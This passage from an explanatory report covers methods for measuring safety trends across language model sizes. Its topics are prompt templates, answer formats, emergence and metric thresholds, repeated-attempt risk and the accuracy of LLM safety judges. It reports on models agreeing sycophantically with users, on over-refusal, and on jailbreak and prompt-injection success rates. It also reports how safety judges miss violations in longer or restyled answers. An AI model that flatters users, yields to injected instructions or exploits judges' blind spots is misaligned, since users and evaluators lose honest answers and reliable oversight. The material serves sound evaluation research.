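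Gringras tentatively suggests that more capable models may split up a task more thoroughly and so carry more of the pressure into the sub-questions. Models that mentioned the user's politics or opinions in the sub-questions tended to agree with the user, and Opus mentioned them on about half the questions, compared with a quarter for Llama 4. With five models and no measure of capability, the explanation is only a hypothesis.

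In a separate experiment comparing formats, five models answered 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open form, giving 4,400 answers. The figures below are the percentages that were safe or correct.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open | Gap in points |
|--|--|--|--|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
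| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The gap of about 5 to 20 points is an average, and it varied considerably between models. On sycophancy it was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus. GPT-5.2 was 15 points ahead of Opus in multiple choice but 15 points behind in open answers. The study cannot show how format affects a scaling trend, because it has no small models and only one model from each developer. But format can alter a trend only if its effect differs between models, and the study does show that this condition is easy to meet.

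The gaps in the table reflect both the answer format and the scorer, because a fixed rule matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while an LLM judge read the open ones. A lenient judge could produce the same positive gaps without any change in behaviour. The negative gap on MMLU rules out a judge that is equally lenient everywhere, but each benchmark had its own judging instructions, so leniency could differ between them. A second model audited 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, which is only weak evidence against leniency. To separate the effects of format and scorer, an evaluator could have the judge score the multiple-choice answers as well and ask people to score a sample from both formats without knowing which model wrote them.

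The choice of scorer also mattered on the over-refusal questions. Gringras compared the LLM judge with a rule that detects refusals by keywords, and found that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. In one, DeepSeek got 14.2 points worse on borderline requests under the keyword rule but 3.6 points better under the judge. The rule misclassified long refusals that included explanations as partial compliance, so a template that draws out longer answers will also increase the rule's errors.

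### How the figures changed between versions

The study has been substantially revised, and readers may still find the older numbers. The table compares *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, which reported the results early in 2026, with the October 2026 version of the paper.

| Result | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|--|--|--|
| Scored answers | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| BBQ, percent safe in multiple choice | 83.0 | 94.3 |
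| BBQ format gap, points | 16.2 | 4.8 |
| Non-sycophantic answers when asked directly, percent | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| Findings the keyword scorer would have altered | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Reliability of a composite score | 0.000 (0 to 0.752) | 0.251 (0 to 0.879) |

The open-answer rate on BBQ stayed at 99.2 percent, so the correction to the BBQ format gap came entirely from the multiple-choice rate, where scoring was supposed to be mechanical. The other format gaps, the 7.3-point effect of map-reduce, and the 35.6-point spread did not change.

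The reliability coefficient estimates how well differences between the models' average scores would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds. Its rise from 0.000 to 0.251 means less than it seems to, because Gringras still gets 0.00 with the excluded records restored, 0.58 without the sycophancy test and 0.37 with another estimation method. With five or six models, the data are compatible with almost any value.

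The early account called the format experiment preregistered and confirmatory, and reported 18 attempts at falsification with no failures. The October version calls it exploratory, though with a design fixed before the data came in, and no longer gives a total of passed and failed checks. The format gaps are still the best available figures for these benchmarks, but they come from one researcher's pipeline, which he built largely with one of the models under test.

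### Re-testing questions that large models had failed

If inverse scaling comes from the prompt, changing the prompt should remove it. Two studies from 2026 tried this, but both re-tested only material on which larger models had already done worse, so some improvement was almost certain.

For example, suppose a small model and a large model each answer 70 percent of questions correctly under any prompt, but which questions each gets right depends partly on accidents of wording. Out of 1,000 questions, the small model will be right and the large one wrong on about 210. On those 210, the small model scores 100 percent and the large one zero. Under a new prompt, both score about 70 percent on the same questions. The new prompt appears to have raised the large model's score by 70 points and lowered the small one's by 30, although it changed neither model's overall accuracy.

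*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* comes close to this design. The study took the 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which small models had outscored large ones, and gave them to three small and four large models with and without an instruction to be brief. With the instruction, the large models' median answer length fell from 197 tokens to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent. The small models lost 3.1 points, narrowing the gap from 44.2 points to 14.8. The paper takes this difference in response as evidence that wordiness causes the large models' failures. Wordiness may well contribute, but selecting problems this way also produces, by itself, a large gain for the large models and a loss for the small ones, and the design cannot separate the two effects.

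Brief answers also reversed the ranking of small and large models on two of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7. On science questions, they went from leading by 27.3 points to trailing by 15.9. These reversals rest on at most 13 and 11 problems, respectively, and 7.7 points is one problem in thirteen. The rankings also cover only selected failures of the large models, which did better on 715 problems across all five benchmarks under the ordinary prompts.

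Other choices probably inflated the effect. The study acknowledges that it picked its large models partly because they showed the problem strongly, and two of the four fell below its own cutoff of 70 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also asked for a letter, which the ordinary prompt did not. The scorer marked any reply without a recognisable choice as wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from the brief prompt making answers easier to recognise.

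*On the Limits of Scale* has a milder version of the same weakness. It compared two models from the same family on one type of question about images at a time, and counted inverse scaling whenever the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. For each of these cases, the study then re-ran every question of that type, including those the larger model had got right, with both models asked to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from 8 questions to 0. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, the larger model led by at least five in 101, and neither did in the other 178.

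Some of this fall is regression to the mean. If two equally good models disagree on 16 questions, the smaller one will lead by five or more about 10 percent of the time, and those leads will average seven. Because they arise by chance, they tend towards zero under any prompt that reshuffles the answers. Many of the 375 leads were weak enough to have arisen this way. Only about a tenth of those between five and seven questions were statistically significant, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons.

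The strongest cases seem more robust. When the study re-ran six of them with the original prompt on different hardware, individual leads changed by up to 11 questions, but they totalled 189 both times, so they did not shrink overall. All six leads also remained when the answer options were reordered, although one fell from 30 questions to 9. Because the re-run used the same questions, it removes only chance differences in computation, and the leads may still depend partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

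The 96 surviving cases are therefore better evidence than the fall in the median. Cases survived more often on tests of perception than on tests of knowledge. On MME, which asks yes-or-no questions about pictures, 49 percent survived, compared with 8 percent on the main part of MMMU, which has university-level problems. Both sets started with a median lead of seven, so a difference in initial strength does not easily explain the gap.

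Even so, the study does not show whether step-by-step reasoning makes inverse scaling rarer overall, because nobody re-ran the other 10,059 comparisons, and some of those might show inverse scaling under the new prompt. Part of the narrowing also came from the smaller models, which lost 3.9 points on average while the larger ones gained 5.2. One model family still answered nearly all diagram questions with a bare letter, so the new prompt changed almost nothing there.

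The simplest remedy is to run the new prompt on every case. If that is impractical, an analyst can select cases using half the questions and re-test them on the other half. A neutral paraphrase of the original prompt is a useful control because it changes incidental wording without adding brevity or reasoning. The effect of the new prompt is then the difference between its results and those of the paraphrase.

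### Whether stronger models depend less on the prompt

There is only limited, mixed evidence on whether models become less sensitive to a question's phrasing as they improve. They might, since a capable model should understand a question however the tester phrases it.

In the test of reviewing instructions described above, models with higher starting scores on BBQ generally lost less under the aggressive wording, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across the six models Gringras tested. The pattern on TruthfulQA is even neater, but it is harder to interpret because Opus had little room to improve. Opus started at 98.3 percent and gained 0.4 points out of a possible 1.7, while Llama 4 gained 18.7. The BBQ result does not have this flaw, since models with high scores had plenty of room to fall. However, it comes from only six models, each from a different developer, and one set of wordings.

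A model can be stable under one change to the test and not another. Opus changed least under the aggressive wording on BBQ but most between answer formats on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gap between formats on sycophancy but the second-largest fall on BBQ.

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, reports a prompt that raised GPT-4o's score on GSM8K but lowered GPT-5's, compared with a plain request to think step by step. The prompt instructed the model to act as a pure reasoning engine, follow a list of rules and use no common sense. GPT-4o scored 97 percent with this strict prompt and 93 percent with the plain one, while GPT-5 scored 94.0 and 96.4 percent respectively. An analyst who used only the strict prompt would conclude that the newer model was worse at arithmetic, even though it scored higher than the older one with the plain prompt.

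The GPT-5 half of this result is fairly solid because it rests on 1,317 problems, but the GPT-4o half rests on only 100. The prompts gave different results on four of those 100 problems. The strict prompt did better on all four, which would happen one time in sixteen if the two prompts were equally good. Khan's scoring program also looked first for a "Final Answer" label, which only the strict prompt requested, and otherwise usually took the last number in the response, so the scoring method varied with the prompt here too. These weaknesses don't justify assuming that prompt effects cancel out when models of different scales are compared. An evaluator can check by running several templates on the smallest and largest models in the series before choosing a template.

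### How many templates to run and how to average them

The number of templates needed depends on how much the trend varies between them. Suppose a pilot tests a small and a large model on five paraphrased templates, and the large model's sycophancy rate minus the small model's is 2, 9, −3, 6 and 11 percentage points. The mean difference is 5 points and the standard deviation is 5.6, so the standard error is 5.6/√5, or 2.5. With only five templates, the 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 12, so we can't tell from the pilot which model is more sycophantic.

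With *T* templates, the standard error is *s*/√*T*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the trend across templates. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 16 templates in this example. If *s* were 2 points, five would be enough. An evaluator with no pilot data might start with ten and add more if the interval still includes values that would change the decision. Adding templates does not make up for having too few questions, because every template uses the same unrepresentative set.

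An evaluator can use sixteen templates without running every question under all of them, by assigning each question to a few templates at random, as long as every model receives the same pairings. A thousand questions spread over many templates usually give a better estimate of the average trend than the same thousand under one template, because the peculiarities of any single wording affect the estimate less.

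An analyst who averages across templates should calculate the trend within each template first, then report the mean alongside the individual trends. Equal weights suit templates that are equally good ways of asking the same thing. If ten of twelve templates are trivial rewordings of one another, it is better to average those ten first and count them as one. For a claim about what users will encounter, the weights should reflect how users write. For a claim about the worst case, the analyst should use the worst template.

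Choosing the best template for each model separately measures what a model can do with a well-chosen prompt, but it favours models whose scores vary more across templates. If two models have the same average score but standard deviations across templates of 6 and 3 points, choosing the best of ten templates for each will put the more variable model about 4.6 points ahead. If small models' scores vary more, this alone would look like inverse scaling.

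Scores from the multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a benchmark should not be averaged together. Gringras recommends publishing both scores for every safety benchmark, which for a scaling trend means plotting a separate line for each format. The mean of the two would not correspond to any format in use, and it could show no trend if the lines slope in opposite directions.

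## Choosing a metric: when a sudden jump comes from the score

An analyst can change the metric without collecting new answers. This choice matters most for claims of emergence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict emergent abilities. If so, a dangerous ability might arrive without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the published jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

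### How steady progress turns into a jump

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors at different steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|--|--|--|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
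| 0.7 | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

If these were four models in order of size, the middle column would show steady gains, while the last would show an ability that the two smallest models lack and the largest has nearly mastered.

Schaeffer and colleagues derive the same pattern from scaling laws. A model's loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. Loss usually falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, so they write it as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), which rises smoothly with *N*. If the answer has *K* tokens and all must match, the score is about *p*^*K*. Counting the wrong tokens gives about *K*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are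 not independent, but the curves still resemble the published ones.

A cutoff can have the same effect in a single step. On a two-option question, a model's answer changes from wrong to right when its confidence in the right option rises from 45 to 55 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, writes such a score as the probability that an underlying quantity exceeds a threshold. Accuracy jumps if a test's questions are about equally hard, because the model crosses the threshold on all of them at about the same time, and climbs gradually if their difficulty varies widely.

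Small tests exaggerate both effects. A model with *p* = 0.5 on the ten-step task succeeds about once in a thousand tries, so it has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. If it does, the analyst will probably report that it lacks the ability altogether.

To test the explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues asked four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped suddenly as the models got larger. The improvement was gradual when the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. More test questions showed that even the smallest model was above chance.

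Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified there appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found more direct evidence by rescoring Google's LaMDA models with a continuous metric, which made the jumps disappear, but they did this for only a few tasks.

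In their survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 is one token away from the right answer but off by 7,000. They also point out that the graph of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look gentle. Both points are fair, but they concern how useful the model is, while Schaeffer and colleagues asked whether its improvement was predictable. The shape of the curve is largely uncertain anyway, because there were only four models and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

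The rule for what counts as a jump is also an analyst choice. Schaeffer and colleagues screened BIG-Bench with a score that divides the total range of results by the typical step between neighbouring models, and counted a jump only if the score was above 100. Berti and colleagues calculate that successive results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would score only 8.5.

### Checking the steps of a Korean benchmark

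A test that records where each answer goes wrong can show whether accumulated errors explain a jump. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, built one with 50 questions about dates and 50 about zodiac signs. A typical date question takes five steps to solve. It names a Korean holiday, shifts it by some days and asks for the resulting date in the lunar calendar. They gave the questions to 20 models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with a worked solution and mark the first wrong step.

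Smaller models got almost nothing right, but scores rose sharply among larger ones. Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the weaker models' results at each step of the task. The lines predicted the five strongest models' results well at every step except the last. The researchers attribute the jump to errors accumulating over the steps and expect that dividing the task into smaller steps would leave only linear trends.

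Their step-by-step results support this only in part. The figures below are for the date questions.

| | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|--|--|--|
| Questions | 50 | 50 |
| Still right before the last step | 15 | 20 |
| Right at the end | 2 | 16 |

Errors accumulated in both models, which had each lost more than half the questions before the last step. They were still close at that point, with 15 questions left for Qwen and 20 for DeepSeek. The last step was the conversion to the lunar calendar, where Qwen succeeded on 2 of its remaining questions and DeepSeek on 16. If DeepSeek had succeeded at Qwen's rate, it would have finished with about 3 correct answers instead of 16. Son and colleagues suggest that the conversion may itself consist of several smaller steps, but they did not measure those steps.

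The location of the jump is also doubtful. Son and colleagues put it at 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, but they also say that scores surge with Qwen2.5-14B, where correct answers rose from 1 in 100 to 8 in 100. By their formula (six times the parameters times the training tokens), that model used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirteenth of the amount they give for the jump.

### When the jump is a real jump in harm

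A jump that comes from the metric may still be worth worrying about. If an attack needs ten steps and fails unless all of them work, a model that completes nine is nearly useless to the attacker. If each step works independently with probability *p*, the chance of damage is *p*¹⁰, which rises from 3 to 90 percent as *p* goes from 0.7 to 0.99. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that, for AI capabilities in general, people often care about the nonlinear metric, and researchers may find the smooth one only after seeing the jump.

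The paper also expresses doubt that anyone can reliably predict one from the other. In the ten-step example, a forecaster who expects *p* to be 0.97, give or take 0.02, has a good forecast of *p* but can predict only that the attack will succeed between 60 and 90 percent of the time.

Many safety claims involve the opposite calculation, because one failure is enough to do harm. If a model fails with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to four invented models, in order of size, with all figures in percent.

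| Failure rate per attempt | At least one in 10 attempts | At least one in 100 | At least one in 1,000 |
|--|--|--|--|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 26 | 95 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 95 | 100 |

Plotted from 0 to 100 percent, the first column looks almost flat. With 100 attempts, the curve rises steeply, and with 1,000, models almost always fail from the second size on. The curve is steepest where *q* is around 1/*n*, so the model size at which the jump appears depends on the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, notes that if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60 percent.

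*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats single-attempt and repeated-attempt rates as different quantities to estimate. The single-attempt rate describes what one user should expect from one question. A developer whose model faces determined attackers, or billions of questions a day, needs the repeated-attempt rate, which is the chance of at least one failure across many attempts.

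Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test of prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6 percent of the time in ten attempts and 63 percent of the time in 100. If the attempts had been independent, these rates would have been 38 percent and 99 percent. They were probably lower because some targets resist almost every attempt.

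Suppose half of all harmful requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2 percent of the time, for an average of 1 percent. An attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 100 times has a 43 percent chance of success, well below the 63 percent in the table. But if 100 users each try a different request once, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63 percent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers this second case with a formula that gives each query its own probability of success, *q*ᵢ. The chance of at least one success is then 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *q*ᵢ).

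They also show how a continuous measure can help predict a thresholded one. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query, including queries that had not produced one, and found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. From 900 queries they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can flag a problem early, but they are too rough for a developer to determine whether a risk is just above or below a limit.

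The number of attempts can also change how much safer a larger model looks. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request, Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama gave a harmful answer to 16.6 percent of requests, and the 8-billion version to 1.6 percent. With 10,000 answers per request, the smaller model gave at least one harmful answer to 99.5 percent of requests, and the larger to 74.0 percent. The ratio between the two failure rates fell from about 10 to 1.3, although the gap grew from 15.0 to 25.5 percentage points. The 8-billion Llama also did better than a Qwen model of similar size with one answer per request, but worse after 1,000.

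The results of these long runs depend heavily on the scorer. If an LLM judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark 63 percent of requests as failures after 10,000 answers to each, even if every answer were harmless. Human reviewers should therefore read the flagged answers, at least for requests with only one or two flags.

### Jumps that remain under a continuous metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps remain under a continuous metric, so the metric does not explain every jump. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them repeatedly during training on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against training loss instead of size. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests of the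 same kinds), all three models performed no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart using the probability that the model gave to the right option, and the threshold stayed where it was. They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It was already falling before the threshold, but the models had not yet beaten the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent, which is (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is certain of a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, so it can halve its score by becoming less confident, without getting better at identifying the right option. The early fall therefore need not contradict the other results. Graphs of continuous metrics need a line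 showing the score for guessing, as graphs of accuracy do, so that readers can recognize this kind of improvement.

Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a jump, with scores climbing gradually once the loss was below 2.2. Anyone extrapolating from models above that loss would have missed the improvement. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so it does not carry over to other model families.

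Berti and colleagues list further cases, including four BIG-Bench tasks on which scores jump even when models get partial credit. One is French-to-English translation, where researchers had also reported a jump in BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. That jump in BLEU is weak evidence because the metric is itself nonlinear. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it can fall to zero when no four-word sequence matches, however good the individual words are. A 2025 experiment by Gu and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that models began to memorise them abruptly above a certain model size. The change was visible in the loss.

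By contrast, Sun and Wang found no sharp jumps across thousands of public models and 12 benchmarks, in a study that Berti and colleagues also describe. However, pooling so many models could hide jumps, because the average over model families rises gradually if each family jumps at a different model size.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output change abruptly at the same moment within a single training run. This shows that sudden change is possible without a threshold in the metric, but it is only weak evidence about how models of different sizes compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not others.

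### Trends drawn from one training run per size

Training is expensive, so most scaling trends rest on one model per size. The same model trained with a different random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, might behave differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. At each of a range of sizes, they trained 200 small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually.

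Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found the two groups.

Suppose failed runs score 5 percent and successful runs score 90 percent. Suppose also that 10, 40, 70 and 95 percent of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score over many runs then rises steadily, from 13.5 to 39, 64.5 and 85.8 percent. An analyst who trains only one model at each size has a 75 percent chance of seeing a single jump from 5 to 90 percent, which may come at the second, third or fourth size. There is also a 21 percent chance that the score falls between sizes, which could be mistaken for inverse or U-shaped scaling. Using the same seed at every size does not remove this variation, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different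 sizes.

Zhao and colleagues saw a related U-shape on a counting task. As the networks became wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered because the number of successful runs changed. Average accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout.

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so a more realistic test used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Its last layers were reset at random 80 times, and each copy was then trained further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10 percent, they split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20 percent of the mix, all the copies reached roughly the guessing level. The loss on MMLU also formed clusters at the 10 percent mix, but the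 ordinary training loss did not. The copies near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so the split mainly reflects whether a model gives a valid letter at all, and much less what it knows.

On the addition task, highly successful runs did appear abruptly once the networks had three layers, so learning it seems to require a minimum size. But most runs succeeded only in larger networks, so an analyst with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

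The experiments used toy networks and a partly reset small model, and none of them measured a safety property. Whether sycophancy or deception also varies in this way between runs of a large model is unknown. An analyst who has the compute for a few extra runs should do them at the model sizes on either side of the jump. If 40 percent of runs succeed at one size, five runs have a 91 percent chance of including both a success and a failure, which is enough to show that a single run at that size is misleading. Estimating the success rate takes many more runs.

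### How to check a claimed jump

The analyst should first state whether the claim concerns a continuous metric, such as the failure rate per attempt, or a thresholded one, such as an attacker's chance of success in 100 attempts. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. That probability is also a threshold, so a claim about a time horizon should name it.

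The analyst should next plot a continuous and a thresholded metric side by side for the same models, marking on each plot the score expected from guessing. If the task has steps, the analyst can also multiply the success rates at each step and compare the product with the observed score. If every rate rises smoothly and the product reproduces the jump, accumulated errors are enough to explain it. If one rate jumps, as it did at the last step of the Korean date questions, the analyst should examine that step more closely. If the continuous metric jumps too, the threshold did not create the jump, and the analyst needs to rule out other explanations, such as variation between training runs.

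As a rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/*n*. A model with no failures on 300 prompts may therefore still fail 1 percent of the time, which would give it a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. The plot should show the upper limit of 3/*n* instead of zero. Larger tests lower this limit. For models whose internals the analyst can alter, Angell and colleagues offer a method that needs fewer samples. They push the model towards unsafe answers, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

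*EvalSafetyGap* recommends fixing the number of repeated attempts in advance and reporting the whole sequence of results, because an analyst who chooses the number afterwards can pick the one that produces the most striking curve. It also recommends reporting the rate per attempt, a measure of how similar the attempts were, and the rule for stopping after a success. For the four invented models above, an analyst would report that the failure rate per attempt rose from 0.1 to 3 percent, and that the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts rose from 9.5 to 95 percent.

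## Choosing a scorer and a definition of the unsafe behaviour

Every metric summarises verdicts on individual answers, and some of those verdicts will be wrong. A scorer can flag a safe answer (a false alarm) or pass an unsafe one (a miss). If neither error rate changes with model size, the measured trend has the same shape as the true one but is shifted and flatter, as in the earlier sycophancy example, where a slope of 4 points shrank to 2.8. The trend keeps its direction as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. Error rates that change with model size are more dangerous because they can hide, reverse or create a trend.

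### How a scorer's errors bend a trend

Suppose larger models write longer, more fluent answers, and an LLM judge misses more of the violations in those answers. The figures below are invented percentages.

| | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| True rate of unsafe answers | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |
| Share of unsafe answers the judge misses | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 |
| Measured rate | 9.0 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

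The true rate more than doubles, but the measured rate hardly changes. If the judge had missed 25 percent at every size, the measured rates would have been 7.5, 10.5, 13.5 and 16.5 percent, and the rise would still be obvious.

False alarms can produce the opposite mistake. If the true rate is 10 percent at all four sizes, and the judge wrongly flags 2, 5, 8 and 11 percent of the safe answers, the measured rate rises from 11.8 to 19.9 percent.

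As before, let *p* be the true rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *b* the miss rate. When all three vary with scale, the slope of the measured rate is

(1 − *a* − *b*)*p*′ + (1 − *p*)*a*′ − *p* *b*′,

where a prime marks the rate of change with scale. The first term is the true trend, flattened. The other two come from the scorer. When unsafe answers are rare, false alarms matter much more than misses: at a true rate of 5 percent, one extra point on the false-alarm rate adds about 0.95 points to the measured rate, while one extra point on the miss rate removes only about 0.05.

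Whether answer length affects accuracy depends on the scorer. *TRACE* (2026) tested two detectors that read an answer while the model is still writing it. On one data set, most false alarms fell in the longest fifth of the safe answers, a pattern not visible in the average false-alarm rate. Such a detector has more chances to cross its threshold in a longer answer, so the result may not apply to a judge that gives one verdict on a finished answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) asked LLM judges to compare pairs of answers and found that length had minimal effect on their safety verdicts. Style may matter more than length. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), small changes to the style of the answers raised a safety judge's miss rate by up to 24 points.

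Random scoring errors do less damage than systematic ones. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, ran 1,000 simulations that randomly flipped verdicts at the rates its judge had disagreed with people. The ranking of models barely changed, with average rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. As the paper acknowledges, this does not rule out systematic bias, which can distort a trend.

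### How accurate LLM judges are

In the best published results, LLM judges agree closely with human labellers. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that handle sound and images, the majority vote of five LLM judges matched the human majority on 92.2 percent of 500 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82. Kappa among the human labellers was 0.84, so the judges had little room to do better.

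A judge with a high agreement rate can still make one kind of error much more often than the other. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for audio models, reports 90.8 percent agreement for its judge on 500 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the safe answers (13.7 percent) and missed 3 of the unsafe ones (1.6 percent). *SARSteer* argues that a judge this strict can only understate the defence's benefit. That holds if the false-alarm rate is the same with and without the defence, but a defence that changes how a model writes may also change that rate.

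Scorers also agree more often by chance when most answers belong to one class. Two scorers who each label a random 90 percent of answers harmful will agree about 82 percent of the time. This may be why *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health conversations, found that its judge agreed with people 78 to 87 percent of the time but had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.33 to 0.39.

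Judges differ in which way they err. *UDHRBench* (2026), which covers human rights, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Fanar had the most lopsided ratio, at least 14 to 1, which fell to about 5 to 1 when the judging prompt included worked examples. One judge also gave no verdict on many of the violations because its built-in safety filter blocked it from scoring them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that performance also varies by type of harm, with judges better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice.

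Small general-purpose models can be very poor judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four scorers with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97 percent of the harmful answers, while three general models with 3 to 7 billion parameters caught 65, 17 and 6 percent. Stronger judges make fewer errors, but they are still not fully reliable. On a general judging benchmark, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order of the two answers being compared. The smallest judge changed its verdict 32 percent of the time, and the strongest ones did so 12 to 15 percent of the time.

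Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 80 percent of the time reach about 90 percent by majority vote if their errors are independent, but stay at 80 percent if they all fail on the same answers. For juries made up of copies of one model, *When the Judge Changes* found that predictions assuming independent errors missed the true accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points.

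*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the harshest result for safety judges. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers to adversarial prompts from four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On a subset balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did on average only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had flagged. This left out the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the judges' accuracy on a full set of answers would be much higher. The study does show that flags can be unreliable, since people found harm in only 1,437 of the flagged answers, about 22 percent, even though they counted partial compliance as harmful. It cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

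Rules that look for refusal phrases are cheaper to run but cruder, as the earlier over-refusal results showed. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, gives a rough idea of how well these phrases predict safety labels. It found that 78 percent of answers that opened with an apology or a refusal were labelled as preferred for safety, as were 67 percent of answers containing words such as "cannot".

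### Errors that differ from model to model

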